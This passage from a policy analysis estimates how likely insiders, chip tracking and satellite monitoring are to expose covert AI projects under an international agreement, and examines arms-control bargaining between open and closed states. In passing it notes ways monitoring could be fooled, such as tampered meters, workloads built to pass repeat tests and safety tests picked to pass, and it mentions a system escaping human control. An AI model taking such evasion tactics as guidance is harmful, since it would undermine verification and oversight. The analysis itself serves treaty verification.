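| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes deliberately kept his estimates of the leak rates low by assuming the largest plausible headcounts and the longest realistic durations. He then applied the lowest of the three rates to the hoaxes. At that rate, a fake moon landing involving all 411,000 people working for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

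At the same rate, a project of the size that worries treaty designers is much less likely to be exposed. A group of 1,000 people would have about a 2% chance of exposure over five years, and an even chance of keeping its secret for about 170 years. Grimes wrote that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but by his own calculation about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of failure. At his highest rate, however, the chance of exposure for 1,000 people over five years is about 70%.

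Grimes takes both PRISM and the FBI scandal to have lasted six years, so the 60-fold difference between their rates comes almost entirely from his headcounts of 30,000 for PRISM and 500 for the FBI. The 30,000 is the whole staff of the NSA, and Grimes says that far fewer would have known about PRISM. The 500 is the modern number of FBI forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis at the centre of the affair. Both rates are reliable to an order of magnitude at best.

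The dates are also questionable for a verifier's purposes because Grimes measured how long it took for the public to find out, and people may raise concerns well before then. Frederic Whitehurst sent his superiors at the FBI several hundred letters between 1992 and 1997, and people had raised ethical questions about Tuskegee in the mid-1960s, before it became public in 1972. With a treaty inspectorate ready to receive complaints, the first report might have come much sooner.

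In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes acknowledged that he had misapplied his formula to groups whose size changes over time. His original curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling as the conspirators died, which is impossible. The correction does not affect groups of constant size. His formula also limits the expected number of leaks to one a year, however many people know the secret. If one instead adds up everybody's rate, as in the formula above, the moon hoax reaches a 95% chance of exposure in 1.8 years rather than 3.7. The two methods agree closely for a few thousand people, so the difference hardly matters for AI projects.

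### Rates from weapons and surveillance programmes

None of Grimes's cases is a weapons programme or comes from a closed state. Three of the programmes that insiders exposed have enough published numbers to roughly estimate the exposure rate, by dividing one exposure by the person-years before it.

If the number of people with access to the warrantless wiretapping programme grew evenly from 500 in June 2002 to 3,033 in January 2007, they had kept the secret for a combined total of just over 5,000 person-years when the New York Times published its story in December 2005. Counting Tamm's as the only report gives a rate of about 1 in 5,000 per person per year, roughly fifty times Grimes's estimate for the same agency, which counted everyone who worked there. The higher estimate is still shaky because Tamm had no official access. If the newspaper's other sources, nearly a dozen people, all had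 official access and each counts as a report, the rate is nearer 1 in 450.

About 150 people worked in the underground section at Dimona. If that number held for some 25 years, Vanunu's disclosure came after roughly 4,000 person-years of work. But Vanunu had already left his job when he spoke, so former workers who still know the secret should count too. Including them would lower the rate of disclosure per person-year, perhaps by half.

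Biopreparat had several thousand scientists and technicians. If it grew steadily from nothing to 5,000 people (a guess at what "several thousand" means) over the fifteen years before Pasechnik defected in 1989, its staff worked a total of 37,500 person-years. One defection in that time is a rate of about 1 in 40,000 per person per year. If the organisation had been at full strength from the start, the rate would be 1 in 75,000. If it grew steadily but only a fifth of the staff understood that they were making weapons, the rate among that fifth would be 1 in 7,500.

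Even with an exact headcount, one defection would give only a rough estimate of the underlying rate, because the time until a single random event varies so much. If the true rate had been 1 in 10,000, the secret would have had about a 2.5% chance of lasting as long as it did. If it had been 1 in 1.5 million, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of a defection that early. These two rates are the ends of the conventional 95% range. The higher one is not far below the American figures, so Biopreparat alone doesn't prove that Soviet insiders were much more discreet. The penalties and travel controls they faced give a better reason to think they were.

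The next table shows the chance of exposure within two years, using 1 in 5,000 for an open state and 1 in 40,000 for a closed one.

| People who know | Open state | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 18% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 86% | 22% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 92% |

The difference between open and closed states is greatest for programmes of several thousand people. A very large programme would probably become known in either kind of state, and a team of 50 would probably stay secret in both. Insiders in an open state are therefore only a little more likely to expose a small project, and they would rarely do so in time. The same problem applies to hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so a project that shrinks becomes harder to find, whether through insiders or through the traces it leaves.

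### Why these rates may be too high

All of these rates come from programmes that somebody exposed, which can make them much too high. If 100 secret programmes each employed 500 people for two years, and the true rate were 1 in 10,000 per person per year, insiders would expose about ten of them. A historian who knew only about those ten would count ten exposures in at most 10,000 person-years and conclude that the rate was at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the true rate.

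Grimes accepts that his method may have this bias, but he thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it, so that the true rate for most conspiracies is higher than his estimate. He may be right about large American agencies, where the headcounts were very generous. For small, well-guarded programmes, nobody can tell whether he is right, because the number that have stayed hidden is unknown.

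The solution is to include programmes that ended without exposure and that governments later declassified, but these provide only limited evidence. If nobody speaks in $T$ person-years, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/T$, because at that rate the chance of nobody speaking would be $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Suppose that 3,000 people (an invented figure) on the Manhattan Project understood its purpose for two years and none told the public. The rate could still have been as high as 1 in 2,000 per person per year. Some of them did tell the Soviet Union. Those disclosures would count as exposures if the Soviet Union were the other party to a treaty, but not if the question is whether the American public would find out.

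### Where the assumptions fail

**Compartments** reduce the number of people who know. If only 50 of the 500 people on a project understand that the work breaks an agreement, the chance of exposure over two years at the highest rate in the first table falls from 63% to 9.5%. Compartments do leak, as Tamm's case showed, but a verifier can use these leaks only if it collects fragments rather than waiting for a full confession.

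Shared loyalty means that staff do not decide independently whether to talk. A government whose vetting selects one loyal person will tend to select many, and people who work closely together come to share excuses. Suppose there is an even chance that a project's staff will never talk, and an even chance that each of them talks at a rate of 1 in 500 a year. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance that 500 people expose the project within two years is 43%, compared with 63% if they decided independently. Adding staff can never raise the chance of exposure above 50%. Silence is also weaker evidence that there is no programme. The verifier's 20% suspicion falls only to 12% after two quiet years, and it cannot fall below 11% however long the silence lasts.

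Vetting also makes the rate at which insiders speak out depend on the size of the group. A government that needs 50 people can choose the most committed ones, while one that needs 5,000 has to accept some doubters. Small projects therefore have fewer people who might speak out, and each is probably less likely to do so.

The rate also changes over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later application of Grimes's model, describes the process as memoryless, which means that someone who has kept quiet for ten years is as likely to speak next year as someone who learned the secret yesterday. In practice, the people most inclined to speak tend to do so early, leaving a more discreet group. Circumstances can also raise the rate. After about fifteen quiet years, Biopreparat lost two senior people within three years. With 5,000 staff, that is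 a rate of 1 in 7,500 a year. Choosing the window after the event exaggerates the jump, but some jump is very plausible. The long-run average of 1 in 40,000 therefore describes neither period well, and a verifier facing a stable police state should assume a lower rate.

### False alarms

So far every report has been true. Suppose instead that, over two years, there is a chance $f$ that a false report reaches the verifier, whether or not a programme exists. The inference from silence does not change, because false reports are equally likely to be absent in both cases. The inference from a report changes a great deal. After at least one report that the verifier cannot check, the odds that the programme exists are

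$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-(1-f)\,e^{-rNt}}{f}.$$

This example sets $f$ at 10% (an invented figure) and keeps the 20% initial suspicion of a 500-person programme. A report raises the suspicion to 63% if the reporting rate is 1 in 1,000, to 32% if it is 1 in 10,000, and to only 21% if it is 1 in 100,000. In a country where genuine insiders almost never speak, most reports come from somebody else, such as an exile with a grievance or a rival intelligence service. A verifier there could learn almost nothing from either silence or an accusation.

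Concentrating on reports that inspectors can check reduces the problem of false reports. If only one false report in a hundred includes an address, a supplier and a date that are all correct, $f$ for such reports falls to 0.1%. Even at the lowest reporting rate, one such report would raise the suspicion to about 73%, provided that a genuine insider could supply the same details.

### Would AI staff speak more often?

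There are good reasons to expect insiders to expose a covert AI programme. Some AI researchers, unlike most weapons workers, fear that their work could kill everyone, and an agreement would make the hidden work plainly illegal.

The open letter of June 2024 allows a crude estimate of how often insiders speak out. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which gives a rate of about 1 in 400 in a single year. If the 500 people on a covert project reported it at the same rate, the chance of exposure within two years would be about 92%.

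But this estimate is probably much too optimistic. The signatories revealed no secret and risked, at worst, their careers and some money. Many other employees may have agreed with them and not signed, which raises the estimate. But signing a letter is a far smaller step than telling a foreign inspector about a government project. People who object strongly to a covert programme would also decline to join or would quit early, some before learning anything worth reporting. Those who stay could tell themselves that the other side was cheating too, as Soviet leaders did when they set up Biopreparat.

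For a 90% chance of exposing a 500-person project within two years, a verifier needs $rNt$ to be about 2.3, which requires a rate of about 1 in 430 per person per year. That is about twelve times the rough figure for an open state and over ninety times the one for a closed state. Private meetings with inspectors, asylum and rewards would have to raise the rate that much, or the project would have to involve many more people. A twelvefold increase seems possible where people can already speak fairly safely and mostly lack a good channel, but a ninetyfold increase is hard to imagine where the state can retaliate by detaining an engineer's parents.

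A programme that used AI systems for most of its research would undo the gains from a better reporting channel. If the channel made each person ten times as likely to report, but automation cut the staff from 500 to 50, the chance of exposure would be about the same as before.

### Models that do not count people

Some researchers estimate the chance of finding covert programmes without any figure for insiders. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, compare two scores on an abstract scale. One, $H$, stands for a state's ability to hide a nuclear weapons programme, and the other, $D$, for the rest of the world's ability to detect it. The chance of detection follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

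$$0.1+\frac{0.9}{1+e^{0.4(H-D)}}.$$

The hiding score $H$ starts at 20 and the detection score $D$ at 50, which makes detection practically certain. If the scores are equal, the chance of detection is 55%. The curve is steep in the middle, so a detector five points ahead succeeds 89% of the time and one five points behind succeeds 21% of the time. The chance never falls below 10%, however good the hiding.

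Allison and Herzog expect AI to improve hiding quickly and smoothly, while detection improves in occasional jumps after a crisis. If states attempt one covert programme every twenty years on average, the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years is 16% if AI levels off. The chance rises to 33% if the ability to hide doubles every seven months until it nears a ceiling, and to 76% if the better odds of hiding also lead more states to try. Large early investments in detection would cut the 16% risk almost to zero, but the 33% risk only to 32%.

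The model is presented as a heuristic and not a forecast, which seems right, since its scores don't measure anything. The rate of attempts has the same selection problem as the reporting rates. It is based partly on a count of four secret programmes uncovered since 1991, two of which began earlier. If only half of all such programmes are uncovered, the true rate of attempts is twice as high as this count suggests.

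Insiders could enter this model only through the 10% floor. A staff of 500 over two years, at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, would account for almost exactly that much on their own. Allison and Herzog keep the floor constant, but they also expect AI to replace some of a weapons programme's skilled staff. If part of the floor reflects the chance that insiders talk, it should fall as AI improves. By their calculation, lowering the floor from 25% to 5% would raise the expected number of undetected attempts by about a quarter.

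The most detailed published estimate for AI agreements comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In July 2026 it released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends but does not predict, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on covert projects, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. The group says its members had differing intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

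This estimate measures chips and cannot be turned into a reporting rate. A defector's testimony would seldom be unambiguous, so the United States might well have heard from an insider and still be inside the interval. The timing is also bad for whistleblowing, because anyone who helped to move the chips in the year before the deal would have broken no agreement and had no inspectorate to tell. They would be useful to a verifier only if they came forward later, once hiding the chips had become illegal and somebody had explained to them what they had seen.

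## Does monitoring of AI chips make insiders unnecessary?

Chip monitoring could largely replace insiders for catching big secret projects, but not for catching small ones or cheating inside declared data centres. If inspectors knew where nearly all the world's AI chips were and what they were doing, a government would struggle to hide a training run on 100,000 of them, even if its engineers were too frightened to report it. The danger from projects that monitoring missed would depend mainly on how fast AI research reduces the number of chips a dangerous system needs.

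### What inspectors could learn without anyone talking

Inspectors would have to track new chips, find the ones that already exist, and check what all of them are doing. Tracking new chips is the easiest of these tasks because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow every chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If inspectors lost track, governments could halt production. At present, a factory for advanced chips would be too large and complex to build in secret. Once the tracking worked, the only chips outside it would be those hidden before the agreement or stolen on the way to a data centre.

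Checking what known chips are doing is technically harder. Baker and colleagues describe three methods.

| Method | How it would work | What is still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip logs traces of its work, which inspectors analyse without seeing trade secrets | The supplier might have built in a back door, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | How to prove from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work |
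| Power meters and other sensors | Meters show roughly how much computing took place, and a trusted cluster repeats samples of the declared work | How to spot code and data written to fool the repeat test |

Suppose power meters show 10,000 chips working at full speed for 30 days, which is 300,000 chip-days. The company declares training runs that account for 240,000. It could have used the other 60,000 to train something secret, or lost them to inefficient code. To tell the difference, inspectors need to know how efficiently the declared work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list among the open problems. They expect that cheats could get around all three methods until researchers have made much more progress.

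Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is more optimistic and estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote part of the *AI 2040: Plan A* scenario, so he is not neutral. Until the technology is ready, inspectors would have a cruder option. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch off any cluster whose activity they cannot identify and check that it stays off. This would work at any site inspectors control, but it would also stop legitimate work there, which would make governments less willing to join.

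### How many chips would be missing?

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. That figure, about 5% of the total, is a guess about future tracing.

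Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres covers sites holding only 15% of the chips, although Epoch looked only for very large sites. However, a million hidden chips could not all sit in one secret building, because if each was about as powerful as an H100, they would need roughly 1,000 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

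The estimate connected with *AI 2040: Plan A* is lower. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips by looking for giant data centres and following the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and others. The remaining 1.5% appears to be rounded from 1.4%, the pessimistic end of the scenario's range for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could hide. The range comes from a model that assumes the United States carries out the plan well.

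Astral Codex Ten then concludes that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips would be under observation, which does not follow from that range. If China held a tenth of the world's computing power, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding 14% of its own, though the hidden project would still be small by world standards.

Smuggling makes the starting inventory uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so most of the median estimate covers undocumented smuggling. The range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced worldwide. An agreement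 that let China declare these chips without penalty would reveal some of them. A reseller's employee who knew where the others were shipped could be more useful for finding them than satellite imagery.

### How small a site can hide

Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers that normally serve much larger buildings. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts, which is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller sites in the sample.

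Electricity records have a similar limit. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check each one. But a container with 100 H100-equivalents uses about 0.1 megawatts, about as much as each of millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone. A government could also generate its own power and leave no record with a utility.

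How much a small site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training runs above a set number of calculations. The strictest threshold, $10^{24}$, is in the draft treaty that would also limit unmonitored holdings to 16 H100-equivalents. The two loosest proposals set theirs at $10^{27}$. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach these thresholds, assuming that each H100-equivalent can do $10^{15}$ calculations a second and that training uses 40% of this.

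| H100-equivalents | Time to reach $10^{24}$ | Time to reach $10^{25}$ | Time to reach $10^{27}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

With a limit of $10^{27}$, a site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need at least eight years to exceed it, so a verifier could do fairly well without insiders. But 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking office building could exceed a limit of $10^{24}$ in a month.

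These detection figures apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their builders deliberately hide them, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They warn that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis of public sources. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

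### Why a small hidden project may not matter

A project with 1% of the world's computing power would train weaker systems and test fewer ideas than its rivals. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a hidden Chinese project with 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. If monitored computing power doubled every year while the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.05% in five years.

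The hidden project could not easily use the large monitored clusters either. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on those clusters for new methods. Researchers who had discovered something on a few secret chips would reveal it as soon as they tried to use it at scale. They might not discover much, since ideas from small experiments often fail at larger scale. Scher also guesses that making such research a crime would cut the worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

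On this view, the silence of insiders in a closed state matters little to other governments, because even if nobody spoke for five years, the project would only have fallen further behind. The argument is persuasive for an agreement like *Plan A*, which lets AI progress continue under supervision. It is much less persuasive for a complete halt, because a slow project eventually overtakes rivals that have stopped. It also does not hold if the main danger is a system that escapes human control, since such a system could do great harm without being the best in the world.

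### Why it may matter anyway

Better methods reduce the computing power needed for any given ability. Let $G$ be the number of times more computing power a dangerous system needs today than a hidden project can supply in a year. If better methods divide the requirement by $g$ each year, the project can build the system after

$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

A project that is 100 times short today would catch up in about 25 years if $g$ is 1.2, in 11 years if it is 1.5, and in a little over 4 years if it is 3. Stolen methods would shorten this further. If they made the project's chips ten times as productive at the start, the three periods would fall to about 13, 6 and 2 years. (All of these numbers are invented.)

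A delay of more than a decade is therefore believable if methods improve slowly. *Plan A* tries to ensure this by getting most of its progress from extra chips and restricting research on new methods. But chip monitoring is enough without insiders only if research stays slow, and it is bad at detecting secret research.

Scher argues that AI research looks harder to detect than past work on weapons of mass destruction, because chips and data centres are its only ingredients with a noticeable physical presence and it needs relatively few of them. The equivalent of eight H100s, enough for about half of the innovations he cites, would fit in a small room. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster. He adds that nobody has publicly established how much a chip shortage slows AI research, so the size of the danger is uncertain.

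A hidden project could also steal its methods. Scher doubts that AI companies could keep out a well-resourced government, and a valuable trick for training a model may be short enough to remember. If the project steals a finished model that can do AI research, it needs far fewer chips to run the model than the developers needed to train it, and perhaps few human researchers.

Participants in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario disagreed about whether secrecy would help. The scenario would make research ideas public, which would let everyone watch what developers were doing but would also let hidden projects read the ideas. One critic wanted to limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and to station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that if one of those laboratories found an extremely efficient method,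 both governments would know it and each could use it without the other's knowledge. Openness seems the better choice while new methods still need a lot of chips, because it makes cheating by declared companies easier to notice. Openness would be dangerous if a method appeared that worked on modest hardware.

Both sides accept that small hidden projects will eventually matter. According to Astral Codex Ten, agreements between states that do not trust each other become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous system. The two sides disagree about whether that point is a few years or a few decades away.

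### What only people could reveal

Some violations would leave little or no trace in the monitoring data.

| Violation | What the monitoring would probably show | What an insider could add |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading safety test | The declared test ran on the declared model | The staff had picked a test they knew the model would pass |
| Successful tampering with chips or meters | Normal readings | Who did it, and to which equipment |
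| Banned research on a few chips or on paper | Nothing | The subject, the team and the address |
| Use of stolen methods or models | Nothing, if they stay on hidden chips | What the project stole and when |
| Chips hidden before the agreement | Gaps in sales records | The building where they are |
| Plan to break the agreement later | Permitted work until the day it happens | The order and the date |

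A recruited agent or an intercepted message could provide the same facts as a whistleblower, and a code reviewer might notice some banned research done on a company's declared computers.

The last row, a plan to break the agreement later, is the hardest to cover by technical means. Suppose a government intends to expel the inspectors next spring and use all its monitored data centres to work on a banned system. It would have a great deal of computing power immediately, because the agreement had allowed it to keep the chips. Power meters and network taps would show lawful work up to the last day, so only someone who had seen the plan could warn other governments months ahead. A treaty could reduce this danger by keeping large clusters in third countries, or by equipping them so that either side could switch them off, although a state that controls the building may find a way around the switch.

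Chips hidden before the agreement are a more temporary problem. If inspectors tracked all new chips, they would need to search for old ones only once. Rewards and private meetings with inspectors may therefore be most useful in the first year or two, when drivers, electricians and resellers still remember where the chips went and the monitoring technology is least ready.

### When the silence of insiders matters again

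Good monitoring reduces the importance of the difference between open and closed states. Suppose that instruments detect a covert project with probability $t$ in either kind of state. Suppose also that insiders independently expose it with probability $o$ in an open state and $c$ in a closed one. The open state's project is then more likely to come to light by

$$(1-t)(o-c).$$

The rough rates from past programmes gave about 18% and 2.5% for a project of 500 people over two years, a difference of 15.5 percentage points. If instruments would catch the project 90% of the time, the difference shrinks to 1.6 points. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, it is still 12.4 points. (Both detection rates are invented, but the higher one might suit a very large data centre and the lower one a site of 1,000 chips.)

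The formula assumes that the instruments work equally well in both kinds of state, which may not be true. Epoch found data centres using satellite images, permits and company documents, and open states publish far more permits and company documents. Satellites can observe a state without its permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace and power monitoring needs the cooperation of its utilities. If instruments caught 90% of projects in the open state and 60% in the closed one, the total chances of exposure, including by insiders, would be about 92% and 61%. This difference of 31 points is twice the difference that insiders alone would produce, so poorly designed monitoring could make an agreement more lopsided. To prevent this, inspectors would need the same legal access to utility records, sales records and buildings in every member state.

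Even with equal access, insiders' silence would matter again if better methods cut the number of chips a dangerous project needs from 100,000 to a few thousand while it still employed several hundred people. Satellites might miss a project of that size, and staff in an open state would be several times more likely to expose it than staff in a closed one. If a project needed only 50 people and a few hundred chips, the difference between the two kinds of state would shrink again, because insiders would rarely expose it in either. The agreement would then be less lopsided, but neither side could be confident that the other was complying.

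## Does one-sided openness weaken democracies in arms control bargaining?

One-sided openness probably weakens a democracy's position somewhat. A closed state can learn a lot about it without inspections, so it gains less from mutual inspections and can ask for more in return. The disadvantage is smaller when both governments badly want the agreement, and when the open state still has secrets that its rival cannot learn from public sources. American AI companies have many such secrets.

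### The argument and its Cold War form

Suppose that the United States and China are negotiating limits on AI training. The argument that the United States starts at a disadvantage goes like this:

1. China already learns a great deal about American AI projects from newspapers, congressional hearings, lawsuits, building permits and leaks.
2. Chinese inspectors in the United States would therefore add little to what China knows.
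3. The United States knows much less about Chinese projects, so it needs inspectors with wide powers in order to learn as much.
4. Those inspectors would cost China more, because they would see things that no outsider has seen, including some that have nothing to do with AI.
5. China can therefore refuse mutual inspections at little cost to itself, or demand something for accepting them.

The United States also cannot threaten to withhold its openness, because American newspapers and courts do not take orders from its negotiators.

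American officials complained about this imbalance during the Cold War. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the two superpowers exchange plans of their military bases and photograph each other's territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as a plot to spy on the Soviet Union. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, Secretary of State Christian Herter said that Soviet leaders had "almost complete access to the open societies of the free world" while keeping their own closed. Two days later Eisenhower blamed the flights on a Soviet "fetish of secrecy and concealment". Both men were defending an embarrassing operation and had reason to stress Soviet secrecy, but few people would have disputed that American air bases were much easier to find than Soviet ones.

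Soviet negotiators were willing to let inspectors watch weapons being destroyed, but not to count the ones a state kept. In 1961 Valerian Zorin, a deputy foreign minister, called such counting "an international system of legalized espionage". Khrushchev later explained in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which might have encouraged an attack.

### Bohr's open world

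Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had advised the Manhattan Project, thought that openness should come first. In 1944 he urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Bohr (1950) made his case public on 9 June 1950 in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, arguing that countries could control atomic energy only if each had access to information about what the others were doing, and that this access would itself create trust. *Bohr sees a second chance* quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, as recalling that Bohr thought effective control was impossible without "a very open world" but still wanted privacy for individuals.

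Bohr's proposal treated openness as something the United States could bargain with, contrary to the usual complaint that it weakens democracies. In 1948 he suggested to the US secretary of state that Washington offer mutual openness at a well-chosen moment. The United States would have had something to trade because it would have been giving up secrets it valued. But the offer still asked much more of the Soviet Union, whose government depended on controlling what its citizens could read. That control extended to Bohr's own open letter to the United Nations. Suvorov (1985), *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, introduced its first Russian publication, 35 years after Bohr wrote it.

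### Coe and Vaynman's model

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that governments seldom agree to stop arming, even when an agreement would save both sides money, because monitoring can expose a state's military weaknesses. Inspectors who can confirm that a state is not building missiles may also learn where its forces are and how to defeat them. The state will refuse monitoring that makes an attack on it too tempting, and its rival will refuse monitoring too weak to detect cheating.

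In simplified form, let $T$ be the least transparency that would convince the rival and $S$ the most that the state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

$$T \le S.$$

In Coe and Vaynman's main model, only one of the two states might arm, but they show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both might. They test the idea on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. Khrushchev's reason for refusing inspections fits it well. So does Iraq's suspicion of UNSCOM, the UN inspectors, because American officials told newspapers in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi military communications.

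The model can apply to states that start with different degrees of openness. Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how much of a state's relevant activity its rival can see. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Open state | Closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Visible before any inspection | 50 | 10 |
| Needed to show compliance ($T$) | 60 | 60 |
| Safe maximum ($S$) | 70 | 70 |
| Inspections must add | 10 to 20 | 50 to 60 |

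No equal package of inspections works here. Adding 15 points to each side brings the open state to an acceptable 65, but the closed state reaches only 25 and cannot show that it is complying. Adding 50 points to each would leave the open state completely exposed. Unequal packages work because they can bring both states to between 60 and 70. But if the closed state's safe maximum were 45, because its forces depend on staying hidden, no package would work, and the United States could not solve the problem by becoming more secretive itself.

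Unequal starting points also affect the terms of a deal. Suppose the open state starts at 50 on a transparency scale, the closed state starts at 10, and inspections would bring both to 60. Each state gains 1 for every extra point it can see of its rival and loses 0.6 for every extra point it reveals. The open state gains 50 and loses 6, for a net gain of 44, while the closed state gains 10 and loses 30, for a net loss of 20. If both had started at 10, each would have had a net gain of 20. The open state's initial transparency therefore leads the closed state to want compensation for a deal it would otherwise have accepted.

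These figures leave out the value of the ban itself, which is the reason for negotiating. If the closed state values the open state's restraint at 30, it signs without any payment. If it values that restraint at only 10, it needs at least 10 more, perhaps in trade concessions. The open state can afford this, but two closed states would have exchanged restraint without any payment.

Commentators disagree about how much China would value a ban. Astral Codex Ten argues that China shares many of the United States' fears about AI and is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. Both may be right at different times, since Beijing should become more interested in an agreement if American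 companies pull further ahead, and Washington probably less so.

### What openness is worth at the table

Openness makes a democracy's promises easier to believe, which makes an agreement more valuable to the other side. Setting up a treaty's inspections would take months or years, but in the meantime Chinese officials could follow American projects through the press and take some reassurance if no American insider reported cheating. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its AI development before and would do so again (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Chinese officials could compare that claim with press reports and former employees' accounts, whereas American officials would have to take much more of a similar Chinese claim on trust.

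American openness helps show only whether the United States is complying now. The next president may abandon the agreement, as Donald Trump abandoned Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably believe every American declaration and still doubt that a new agreement would last ten years.

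The open state might also try to trade its transparency for extra inspections in the closed one, but the closed state has little reason to make concessions for information it already has. The open state could argue instead that the treaty should make both sides equally visible, which requires more inspections where less is public. The closed state may reject that as an insult or call it a licence to spy, but the argument gives the open state a principled reason for asking. The argument also has some support from an analysis in *War on the Rocks*, a defence-policy website, which examines a wide range of arms control agreements and includes the insistence on parity and symmetry among the assumptions that negotiators should reconsider.

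### The gap is smaller than it looks

The United States could learn about Soviet weapons without inspections. Photographs from the U-2 and then from satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers. A month later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said publicly that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Washington had to believe Soviet boasts. The first missile agreements, in 1972, also relied on satellites. Intelligence agencies would narrow the information gap less for AI, because satellites miss small data centres, though large ones are fairly easy to see.

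Closed states have also accepted more openness than the bargaining argument would predict. According to Baker, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and allowed inspections for intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones. The Soviet Union first accepted these inspections under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was already opening the country for his own reasons, so the example is weaker evidence that a state intending to stay closed would do the same.

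Open states often dislike inspections when they might be inspected themselves. In 1987 the United States backed away from its demand for very intrusive inspections of Soviet missile sites when Moscow seemed ready to agree. Frank Carlucci, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser and later defence secretary, explained that "the flip side of the coin is its application to us". Congress similarly passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse a short-notice inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention on grounds of national security, although the convention does not allow this. Churchill also resisted Bohr's appeal for openness, writing in 1944 that Bohr ought to be confined.

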